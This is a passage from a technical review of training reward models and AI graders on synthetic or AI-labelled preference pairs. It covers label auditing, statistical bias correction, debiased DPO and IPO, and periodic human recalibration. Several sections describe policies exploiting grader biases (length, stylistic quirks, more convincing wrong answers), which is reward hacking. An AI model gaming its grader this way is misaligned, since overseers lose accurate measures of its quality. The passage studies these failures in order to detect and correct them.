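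| Human labels, best of four rounds | 87.0 |
| Human labels, reward model that only outputs scores | 88.8 |

By this measure, the synthetic pairs did about as well as human labels. Agreement with people improved much less. On MT-Bench, which includes human verdicts on chatbot answers, agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, after varying between 77.5% and 79.0% across rounds. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

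RewardBench may be part of the reason. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that the benchmark's designers built its pairs semi-automatically and then validated them by hand. A grader trained on constructed pairs could have an advantage on such a test. Liu and colleagues also compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks.

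Later work reused the method. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes EvalPlanner, a judge that writes an evaluation plan before it compares two responses. *J1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on 22,000 synthetic pairs, 5,000 of them based on mathematics problems. The judge was rewarded for matching the label and for giving the same verdict whichever response came first. One version of EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench but only 50.9 on JudgeBench, a harder test of correctness on which GPT-4o scored 59.8.

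*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this kind of reinforcement learning the dominant way to train judges. Training this way makes wrong labels more harmful, because it rewards the judge for whatever reasoning leads to the wrong verdict.

### When the worse response is not worse

*BabelJudge* (2026), a test of graders in several languages, also gets its labels by making good responses worse. It states explicitly that a label is valid if the change strictly lowers quality.

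A training example in Wang and colleagues' appendix fails this condition. The instruction asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses reach 35% by the same steps, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. Wang and colleagues kept a judgement that both responses are accurate but that the "difference" response is better because its wording is more specific, although "increase" is arguably the more exact word.

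Their filter could hardly have caught this. If the model picks the intended winner with probability $q$ each time, the pair survives with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{15}.$$

If the model is guessing, the pair is kept 99.997% of the time. Even if the model prefers the intended loser nine times out of ten, the pair is kept 79% of the time, and the judgement added to the training data is one that supports the label. Requiring most of the 15 judgements to agree would be stricter, but would also discard difficult pairs the grader could learn from.

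Correct labels can also teach the grader a trivial rule. Suppose a developer spoils responses by cutting off the last paragraph. Every label may be correct, but the grader can identify every winner by counting words. With the standard reward-model loss, a pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where Δ is the winner's lead in score. This is 0.5 when the two responses are level and 0.007 when the winner leads by five points. Once the grader uses length to give winners a five-point lead, the pairs have about a seventy-fifth of their original influence, so further training on them teaches the grader little else. A policy trained against that grader then learns to write long responses.

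Wang and colleagues' construction avoids the crudest shortcuts because the losing response is a good answer to a different question. When they instead asked a model to write a bad answer, the trained grader scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for their construction. But the grader can still often pick the winner just by checking which response addresses the instruction, without learning how to choose between two relevant answers. This could be another reason for the small gain on MT-Bench.

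In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) start from a response with a known label on one criterion, such as whether it contains a hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response to the same query that should get the opposite label. To avoid giving the judge a shortcut, it keeps style, length and topic the same. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts match the intended label. Adding these pairs to the training of an 8-billion-parameter judge raised its average score over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4. It is an advantage that DeepSeek-R1 is not the model in training, but it comes from the same developer as DeepSeek-V3.2, so the two may well share blind spots.

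### Why more pairs do not remove a bias

Suppose a reward model's estimate of how much readers value some feature, such as a dream in a story, behaves like an average of $N$ independent labels, each with bias $b$ and random error of standard deviation $s$. Its expected squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{N}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $N$ grows. If $b$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 2, the squared error with 100 labels is 0.08, half of it from each term. With 10,000 labels it is 0.0404, and adding more can't bring it below 0.04. Unbiased human labels with twice as much random error ($s = 4$) would reach 0.04 with only 400 labels.

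The formula also assumes the labels' errors are independent, but pairs made from the same few prompts or the same template tend to share errors. If the average correlation between errors is $r$, the second term levels off at $rs^2$ instead of falling to zero. In this example, a correlation of 0.01 keeps that term above 0.04 as well.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on 45,000 pairs labelled by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and another on 110,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model trained on human labels was better, despite having fewer pairs, and combining the two sets did not beat the human labels alone. The combination did best only after they used a small trusted set to learn a separate weight for each pair, which is one way to correct biased labels with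 a few good ones. One of their two test sets also consists of Arena users' preferences, so any comparison that used it would favour the human labels.

Driss and colleagues also prove a related result for a simplified regression problem. If the labels on part of the data are wrong by up to $\delta$, the final error stays above a constant times $\delta^2$ no matter how much of that data there is, even after fine-tuning on a few correct examples.

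A trained grader's accuracy may not show that its labels were bad. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and trained reward models on them. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for one model, and swapping 33% did so for a larger one, but accuracy did not track this decline. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, yet the correlation between scores and response length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39.

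### Skywork's 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and set out to clean them. More than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve the reward model they had started with.

They used two grades of label. "Gold" labels came from human annotators, who could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision. "Silver" labels came from groups of language models. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on silver labels, tested it on gold ones, and used its errors to decide what to label next. If the reward model gave probability $p$ to the annotator's choice on a gold pair, the number of similar pairs they retrieved from the unchecked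 pool was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Each gold pair brought in up to eight new pairs if the reward model got it wrong, and one if the model got it right with 90% confidence. Language models, given similar gold examples, then labelled the new pairs.

These rounds covered about a million pairs, and the rest of the cleaning was automatic. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model on gold labels only. They kept a pair's original label if this model and either the first reward model or the language models agreed with it. This left 26 million pairs. They report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. But at their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, the total would be closer to 100,000, or 0.4% of the final set.

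An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the cleaned pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The next table, from the early version of the project, shows how much human guidance contributed. For the last column, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs that the checks had rejected and added them back.

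| Round | No cleaning | Models only | With human guidance | With human guidance and reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing rejected labels added four points with human guidance but almost nothing without it (74.5 against 74.2 in round 8). Models alone apparently could not distinguish a mislabelled pair from a merely difficult one. Models would probably do worse by themselves than the "models only" column shows, because the reward model used for filtering seems to have come from the human-guided process.

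The benefit of human guidance here came from people who had the means to check facts and run code. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 between the sets of pairs they labelled. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a model-written description of what the user probably wanted, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The benefit may be smaller for stories, where there is less to look up.

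Liu and colleagues also had people check a sample of the automatic decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and with 92% of the reversals. These rates are much higher than the 71% and 60% from filtering with two older reward models, but people still disagreed with about one in seven of the kept labels.

### Auditing a batch by sampling

Suppose a developer has ten million pairs, and people check 300 chosen at random without finding an error. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

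$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If the error rate were 1%, the audit would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. By the usual 95% standard, it therefore cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 100,000 bad pairs. After $n$ checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately $3/n$.

That limit assumes the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

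Rare faults are harder to find. A fault in 0.1% of the pairs affects 10,000 of the ten million, and a sample of 300 misses it with probability $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, people would have to check about 3,000 pairs, which is affordable at Skywork's cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair. For a fault ten times rarer, they would have to check about 30,000.

A rare fault matters if it always biases the grader in the same direction. If ten thousand pairs all train a grader to reward the same phrase, the policy could exploit that preference, whereas ten thousand careless errors spread over every subject would probably do little damage to a batch of this size.

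Faults often cluster in one kind of task, so a random sample is a poor way to look for them. In Skywork's data, information seeking and coding make up 73% of the pairs and role-play only 0.37%. A batch of ten million pairs with the same mix would contain 37,000 role-play pairs. A random sample of 300 would include none of them a third of the time, and the audit would then find no fault in role-play even if every role-play label were wrong.

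Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate sample from each category. Checking 300 pairs from each of Skywork's 12 categories takes 3,600 judgements and gives each category its own limit of about 1%. Being 95% sure that all 12 limits hold at once takes about 550 pairs per category. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer weights each category's error rate by that category's share of the batch.

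In targeted sampling, people check pairs that already look suspicious, for example because two graders disagree or a grader's verdict changes with the order of the responses. If 5% of flagged pairs contain errors, compared with 0.1% of all pairs, checking 59 flagged pairs gives a 95% chance of finding an error. A random check would need about 3,000 pairs for the same chance. But the error rate among flagged pairs is a poor guide to the rate in the whole batch, and warning signs exist only for faults that someone has anticipated, so developers also need to check some pairs at random.

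An audit of labels on matters of taste will probably find some disagreement. If people disagree with 14% of the labels, as in Skywork's check, a sample of 300 will contain about 42 disagreements, many of them reasonable differences of opinion. The developer therefore needs to check whether the disagreements mostly go in one direction. If people prefer the longer response about half the time, random errors would favour it in about 21 of the 42 cases. If the labels favoured it in 35, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the developer would have found a bias that the overall 14% does not show.

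### From reading labels to a trial run

It makes sense to run the cheaper checks first, because a batch that fails them is not worth an expensive test.

The first check is whether the labels are correct. For tasks with known answers, a program can compare each label with the answer. For others, a separate model can judge each pair in both orders, as Zangooei and colleagues' auditor does. A developer can also check whether the labels can be predicted from shortcuts by training a small classifier on length and formatting alone, or on the two responses without the instruction. If the classifier predicts the labels well, a grader could use the same shortcuts. These tests miss errors that the auditing model shares with the model that made the pairs, and shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

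The next check is whether the batch covers enough different cases, which the number of pairs can easily overstate. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) matched each poor tutoring response with every better one, producing 52,540 pairs from far fewer responses. After sampling from these, the full synthetic set had 11,346 pairs. Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, along with any pair whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. Exact matching misses paraphrases and templates reused across a thousand topics. A varied batch can still be biased, since its labels can favour long answers on every subject.

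The human labels used for comparison should come from people who have not seen the AI's verdict, and the results should be reported separately for each category because an overall figure can hide declines. Over five rounds of training, Wang and colleagues' grader gained one point in overall agreement with people on MT-Bench. Its agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% for coding but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% for role-play and from 70.0% to 68.5% for writing. The falls may be chance, since the figures vary between rounds.

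Skywork's own comparison by category is less independent. Language models working alone agreed with the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar gold examples, they agreed on 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools. But the original annotators had used AI assistants and model-written guidelines, so their labels were not blind, and a system that used the same guidelines had an advantage in reproducing those labels. The higher agreement therefore does not show that the guided models understood human preferences better than people did. Even a blind comparison would cover only the responses in the batch.

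That limitation is serious because training depends on how the grader judges the policy's own responses. In the experiments with graders trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, high agreement on other models' responses did not prevent over-optimisation. A developer can therefore sample several responses from the current policy to each of a few hundred prompts, have people rank them blind, and compare the rankings with those of a grader trained on the batch. The responses with the highest grades need extra attention, since training will make them more common. This check can find faults that the policy has already begun to exploit, but developers have to repeat it between rounds because the policy may start exploiting others after further training.

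The most direct test is a trial training run. The developer trains one copy of the policy on the new batch and another on a trusted or earlier one, and people compare their outputs without knowing which is which. This comparison detects only the faults that affect the finished policy. Lee and colleagues at Google showed that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of those effects. Skywork ran trials without human judges. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, a policy trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for one trained with the company's previous reward model of the same size. Because policies can learn to exploit AI judges, the same comparison with human judges would be stronger evidence.

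A trial run with human judges can also miss faults. With about 400 comparisons, the margin of error is 5 percentage points either way, so a fault confined to role-play could ruin the role-play responses without visibly changing the overall result. A poor result also does not show which pairs caused it. And a trial is usually shorter than the full run, so it can end before the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the labels.

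## How can a few human labels correct a biased AI grader?

When people and an AI grader judge some of the same outputs, the developer can measure the grader's error on those outputs and subtract it from the grader's verdicts on the rest. Survey statisticians have long used a few expensive measurements to correct cheap ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to predictions from any machine-learning system. Its confidence intervals stay valid even if the predictions are poor.

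### Subtracting the measured error

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's responses to an older model's. An AI grader compares 10,000 pairs of responses and picks the new model's in 70% of them. The grader and people both judge another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. The grader picks the new model's response in 71% of these, and people pick it in 63%. The grader and people disagree on 20% of the 400 pairs.

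Let $G$ be the grader's verdict and $H$ the human one, each 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}G_j}_{\text{AI labels alone}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i-H_i)}_{\text{measured error}},$$

with $N$ = 10,000 and $n$ = 400. Here it is 70 − (71 − 63) = 62%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-H)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{N}},$$

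or 4.4 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would have given 63%, plus or minus 4.7. So 10,000 AI labels have narrowed the margin by a third of a point.

The AI grades add little precision because the corrected estimate's uncertainty now comes from measuring the grader's error. The difference $G-H$ is +1 on 14% of the 400 pairs, −1 on 6% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.194. The variance of the human verdicts is only slightly higher, at 0.233. If the grader disagreed with people on 30% of pairs, the corrected estimate would usually be less precise than the human labels alone.

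Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by giving the AI labels an adjustable weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar H_n+\lambda\,(\bar G_N-\bar G_n).$$

The estimate starts from the human average on the 400 pairs. The bracket compares the grader's average on the large sample with its average on the small one, and so indicates whether the 400 pairs happened to favour the new model. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value is

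$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,G)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

which is 0.57 in the example. The last column of the table gives the number of human labels that would achieve the same precision without a grader.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 70% | ±0.9 | none, since the bias remains |
| 400 human labels | 63% | ±4.7 | 400 |
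| Plain correction | 62% | ±4.4 | about 460 |
| Correction with the best weight | 62.4% | ±4.0 | about 573 |

Even with the best weight, the 10,000 AI labels replace only about 173 human ones. A million would do little better, because with unlimited AI labels the equivalent is 583. At the prices Lambert gives, the AI labels are still worth buying, but their number is a poor guide to how many human labels they save.

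### The limit on what AI labels can save

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited AI labels and the best weight, each human label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. The bias itself matters surprisingly little. A grader that also disagreed with people on 20% of pairs, but favoured neither model, would raise the value of the 400 labels to about 594 instead of 583.

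Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than this if the verdicts are binary, the human-labelled cases are a random sample, and the method makes no use of what the prompts contain. They then asked how high the correlation can be when the grader is no better than the model it assesses. Let $b$ be the model's true score, such as its accuracy or win rate, and $A$ the share of cases in which the grader's verdict matches the true one. If

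$$0.5\le A\le b,$$

then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the AI labels can at most double the value of the human ones.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the grader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The grader then makes as many mistakes as the model. In the most useful pattern of mistakes, the grader catches every wrong answer but also rejects an equal number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the grader.

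High agreement with people doesn't by itself show that a grader can tell good responses from bad ones. If people approve of 95% of responses, a grader that approves of a random 95% without reading them will agree with people 90.5% of the time. This grader has no bias on average, but its labels give no information about which responses people approve of.

The theorem's condition does not hold in the worked example, because the 80% agreement is higher than the 63% win rate. The theorem therefore does not rule out a gain of more than twofold, but the actual gain was 1.4-fold. When the win rate is 50%, an unbiased grader must agree with people 85% of the time to double the value of their labels, and about 97% of the time to increase it tenfold.

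Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible gain on real data. A gain of two means that the AI grader doubles the value of the true labels. When GPT-4 replaced expert judges of chatbot answers, the gain stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

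Nobody appears to have refuted the proof, but its conditions may not always hold. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a grader that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle multiply the value of human labels by up to eight. A grader could be that accurate where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised grader.

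Adding more AI graders is less promising, because their errors overlap. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentence pairs in three tasks that many people had already labeled. The models' averaged labels came about as close to the distribution of human answers as the labels of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to 2.4 to 4.0 people.

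Developers can also choose which pairs humans label instead of sampling at random. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects pairs that help to separate what people value from what the grader overrates. If the grader favours length, a pair in which the better answer is also longer is a poor choice, because the grader could prefer that answer for either reason. In tests with 17 AI judges on chatbot comparisons, the method reduced a calculated measure of the resulting policy's error by 29% compared with a similar method that used the same number of labels but ignored the grader's bias when choosing pairs. This result does not show that AI labels can more than double the value of human ones.

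### A correction belongs to one grader and one model

The confidence intervals are valid only if the grader's verdicts are independent of the labels used to measure its error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition, which developers could easily break. If they revise a grader's instructions until it agrees with 400 human verdicts, the error measured on those 400 will be too small. They can set some labels aside for the measurement, but this leaves fewer for the revision. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Zrnic and Candès avoid this trade-off when the labels are used to train the predictor. They train several versions, each without part of the labels, and measure each version's error on the part left out of its training.

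The correction also applies only to the model whose outputs people judged. A grader that is 8 points too generous to one model may be 2 points too strict with another. It might seem safer to transfer the grader's error rates instead of its average error. If the grader recognises a share $a$ of true wins and a share $c$ of true losses, and reports a win rate $p$, the true win rate is

$$\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{a+c-1}.$$

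In the example, $a$ is 57/63 and $c$ is 23/37, which gives 61%. When a new model wins more often, $p$ changes but $a$ and $c$ might not.

This formula needs a competent grader. As the grader's accuracy approaches chance, the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies any error in $a$ and $c$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, when $a$ and $c$ both equal $q$, the number of human labels needed before the correction reliably reduces bias grows in proportion to $2q/(2q-1)^2$. A grader with 55% accuracy therefore needs about forty times as many labels as one with 90% accuracy.

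Even a competent grader can have different error rates on different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), applying the same correction to two models substantially exaggerated the difference between them on engineering questions when Mistral Large was the grader. Some uncorrected comparisons were accurate, but only because the grader's errors on the two models happened to cancel. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output, which helps if people have labelled enough of each kind.

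Training makes this problem worse, because every update produces a new model. In Zhou's self-grading experiment, wrong answers became so much more convincing that error rates measured at the start would have been badly out of date by the end.

### Why mixing in human labels does not remove the bias

Human labels improve training only if they change which responses it favours. Correcting a win rate is not enough, since subtracting 8 points from every grade leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

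The simplest approach is to add them to the AI labels and train on everything. Take one kind of pair, in which people prefer the first response with probability $g$ and the AI grader prefers it with probability $\tilde g$. If human labels make up a share $h$ of the data, training sees the first response win with probability

$$h\,g+(1-h)\,\tilde g=g+(1-h)(\tilde g-g).$$

The bias shrinks only in proportion to the share of human labels. With 400 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, an 8-point bias becomes 7.7 points. Adding more AI labels moves the bias back towards 8 points.

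Suppose people choose the story with a dream in it 45% of the time, while the grader chooses it 60% of the time. With 20% human labels, the dream story still wins 57% of the comparisons in the data, and the policy learns to put dreams in its stories. Human labels would have to make up more than two-thirds of the data before the preference reversed. A developer could give each human label extra weight, but that has the same effect as raising $h$, and it doesn't fully remove the bias unless the AI labels have zero weight.

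If human labels on a small sample of such pairs show that the grader chooses dreams 15 percentage points too often, we can subtract that bias from the grader's 60% to get 45%, however many AI labels there are. The small sample makes the corrected figure noisy, but it no longer errs consistently in one direction.

### Subtracting the bias from the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this subtraction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let

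$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2|x)}\right].$$

This margin measures how much more strongly the policy π favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ than the starting model did. The ordinary DPO loss for the pair, ℓ, is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the label prefers $y_1$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it prefers $y_2$. With $\hat z$ for the AI label and $z$ for the human one, the debiased loss is

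$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell(\hat z_j)}_{\text{(1)}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w_i\,\ell(\hat z_i)}_{\text{(2)}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w_i\,\ell(z_i)}_{\text{(3)}}.$$

Term (1) is the ordinary training loss on the AI labels. Term (2) is the loss with the AI labels on the pairs that people also judged, and term (3) is the loss on the same pairs with the human labels. On average, (1) and (2) cancel, leaving the loss that a fully human-labelled dataset would have given.

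The weight $w$ is there because the human-labelled responses may come from a different model. It is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the responses:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI data}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{human data}}(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI data}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{human data}}(y_2|x)}.$$

If the model behind the AI-labelled data is twice as likely to write each response, the pair counts four times.

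Terms (2) and (3) cancel on any pair where the person and the grader agree, so only disagreements contribute to the correction. If the person chose $y_1$ and the grader chose $y_2$, the two terms sum to $-w\,m/n$, which pushes the policy towards the person's choice with constant force. An ordinary DPO label pushes less as the policy agrees with it more, but this term keeps lowering the loss as long as $m$ grows. A flexible policy that memorised the disagreements could therefore reduce the loss without limit. Xia and colleagues' guarantees assume bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity. In practice, short training runs probably help too.

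Their second method adapts IPO (identity preference optimisation), which does not assume that preferences come from an underlying score for each response. At each step, the current policy writes a new response and the starting model writes two. The AI grader estimates how likely people are to prefer the new one. From this estimate, the method subtracts the average difference between AI and human labels on the human-labelled pairs, weighted to resemble the current comparison, and then updates the policy. In theory, the method's guarantee depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the grader, so one can be sizeable if the other is small.

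Xia and colleagues tested both methods on small models, using 125 million parameters for positive film reviews and 1.5 billion for summaries and dialogue. They started from reference labels, flipped 40% at random to imitate an AI grader, and restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. The table gives win rates over the starting model for reviews, and over reference responses for summaries and dialogue, which were sampled at a low temperature. "Extra human weight" adds a term based only on the human labels.

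| Task and method | Mixed labels | Debiased | Debiased, extra human weight | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DPO | 83.9% | 93.3% | – | 96.1% |
| Summaries, DPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | – | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, DPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | – | 68.0% |
| Film reviews, IPO | 79.9% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
| Summaries, IPO | 66.2% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, IPO | 57.2% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |

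With DPO, debiasing beat mixing every time, closing 77% to 92% of the gap between mixed labels and fully correct ones. The IPO version did less well despite its stronger guarantees, and on summaries a simpler form of IPO trained on the mixed labels slightly outperformed it (73.1%).

These results are weaker evidence about biased graders than they appear, because random flips make every preference look weaker but never make a grader favour dreams or long answers. Xia and colleagues ran a more realistic DPO test on dialogue, with Qwen3-1.7B as the grader and the much larger Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. Debiasing raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Using only the larger model's labels gave 83.7%, so debiasing closed about 60% of the gap. The larger model also judged the results, and no people judged the outputs in any of the tests.

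The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the human labels alone. If 40% of the AI labels are wrong at random and the two responses are equally likely to win, ρ² is 0.04. By the formula for win rates, such labels would increase the effective size of the human sample by at most 4%. Training is not the same as estimating a win rate, but much of the advantage over mixing could come from giving more weight to the correct human labels. Giving the human labels extra weight improved every IPO result, which also suggests this.

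### When the policy leaves the labelled outputs behind

In the main DPO tests, the human-labelled pairs were drawn at random from the same dataset as the AI-labelled ones, so the correct weights were all 1. In longer training, the human labels are for an older policy's outputs, and the weights have to correct for the difference between those outputs and the current policy's.

These ratios can become extreme quickly, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy makes each token of a 200-token response 1% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio for the response is $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3. For a pair of such responses, it is about 53. If each token is 5% more likely, the ratio for a single response is about 17,000.

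A few extreme weights waste the rest of the sample. A standard measure of how many equally weighted labels a weighted sample is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If one of 400 labels has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, their weighted average is only about as precise as a plain average of 24 labels.

Suppose the old policy put a dream in one story in a thousand, and the current policy puts one in half its stories. There is a 45% chance that none of the 800 stories in the 400 labelled pairs has a dream. In that case, the human labels contain no information about how people judge dreams, and no weighting can supply it. If one story does have a dream, its weight is about 500, and one reader's verdict largely determines the correction.

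Xia and colleagues' IPO method clips the weights at a fixed maximum. This keeps training stable, but the clipped correction undercounts the outputs that have become more common. Their proof assumes that no weight needs clipping, which is false when the policy has moved far from the labelled outputs.

A grader that looked unbiased on the old outputs can also become biased on the new ones. Let $\delta$ be the grader's error on a pair, $X$ the difference between the two responses in some feature, such as length, and $\omega$ how much more common that kind of pair has become. In simplified notation, Du and colleagues show that

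$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\delta X]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\delta X]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta X\big].$$

The first term on the right can be zero because the grader overrates length in stories and underrates it in summaries, so the two errors cancel. If stories become more common, the second term is no longer zero, and the grader rewards length overall. Du and colleagues derive this for the case where developers choose which pairs to label, but a policy that changes what it writes has the same effect.

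*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies similar weights to the reward model. After each policy update, the method refits the reward model to the old human comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This needs no new labels and should work while the old and new outputs overlap substantially. The paper doesn't pursue the alternative of having people compare fresh responses from the current policy, because that is costly and slow. But once the old and new outputs no longer overlap, the old comparisons can't replace fresh human judgements.

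## How well does periodic human recalibration work, and how often is it needed?

When a policy's outputs no longer resemble those that people labelled, a developer can pause training, have people judge the current outputs, correct the grader, and resume. Ye and Benton ran the most direct test of this procedure, using strong models in place of human judges.

### Pausing to ask the expert

One task was the story writing described earlier. Qwen3-8B was both the policy and the weak grader, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. Haiku was also the weak grader, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two research training programmes.

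Training directly on the expert's grades gave the largest gains, raising the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and used on the order of 100,000 grades. Ye and Benton also gave the weak grader the expert's instructions and trained on its scores alone. This recovered 8% of those gains for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). These results still depended on the expert, who scored saved copies of the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last one before the decline. A developer without these checks would probably have trained too long and achieved smaller gains.

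The simplest way to correct the grader is to rewrite its instructions. For stories, each cycle went as follows:

1. The expert critiques and scores a sample of the current policy's stories.
2. Opus compares ten of the expert's critiques with the weak grader's critiques of the same stories, and writes a rubric meant to bring the weak grader closer to the expert. It does this 20 times.
3. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert on 800 validation stories become the new grader, which averages several gradings of each story.
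4. The policy trains for 50 steps, and the expert scores 100 fresh stories.
5. If the expert's average has fallen by less than one standard deviation, the policy trains for another 50 steps. Otherwise the cycle starts again.

Four recalibration cycles recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert grades, a fiftieth of what direct training used. Writing a rubric took only ten critiques, so most of the grades were for choosing between rubrics and watching for a decline. Nearly all the improvement came early, and rewriting the rubric after the first correction added little. For plans, three cycles also recovered about 35%, with a thirtieth of the expert grades that direct training used, but the weak grader had done slightly better without any rubric.

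Showing the grader examples of the expert's work was less reliable. A single prompt with five examples, used for all tasks, helped little in either setting. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% with about 5,000 expert grades, but the same approach did not help for plans.

### Training the grader on critiques

Fine-tuning the weak grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it on critiques of the starting policy's outputs, then updated it at fixed intervals with critiques of the policy's latest outputs. The fifth column gives the number of critiques in each update per 100 outputs the policy produced in training since the previous update, calculated from the batch sizes.

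| Setting | Critiques at the start | Training steps between updates | Critiques per update | Critiques per 100 outputs | Gain recovered |
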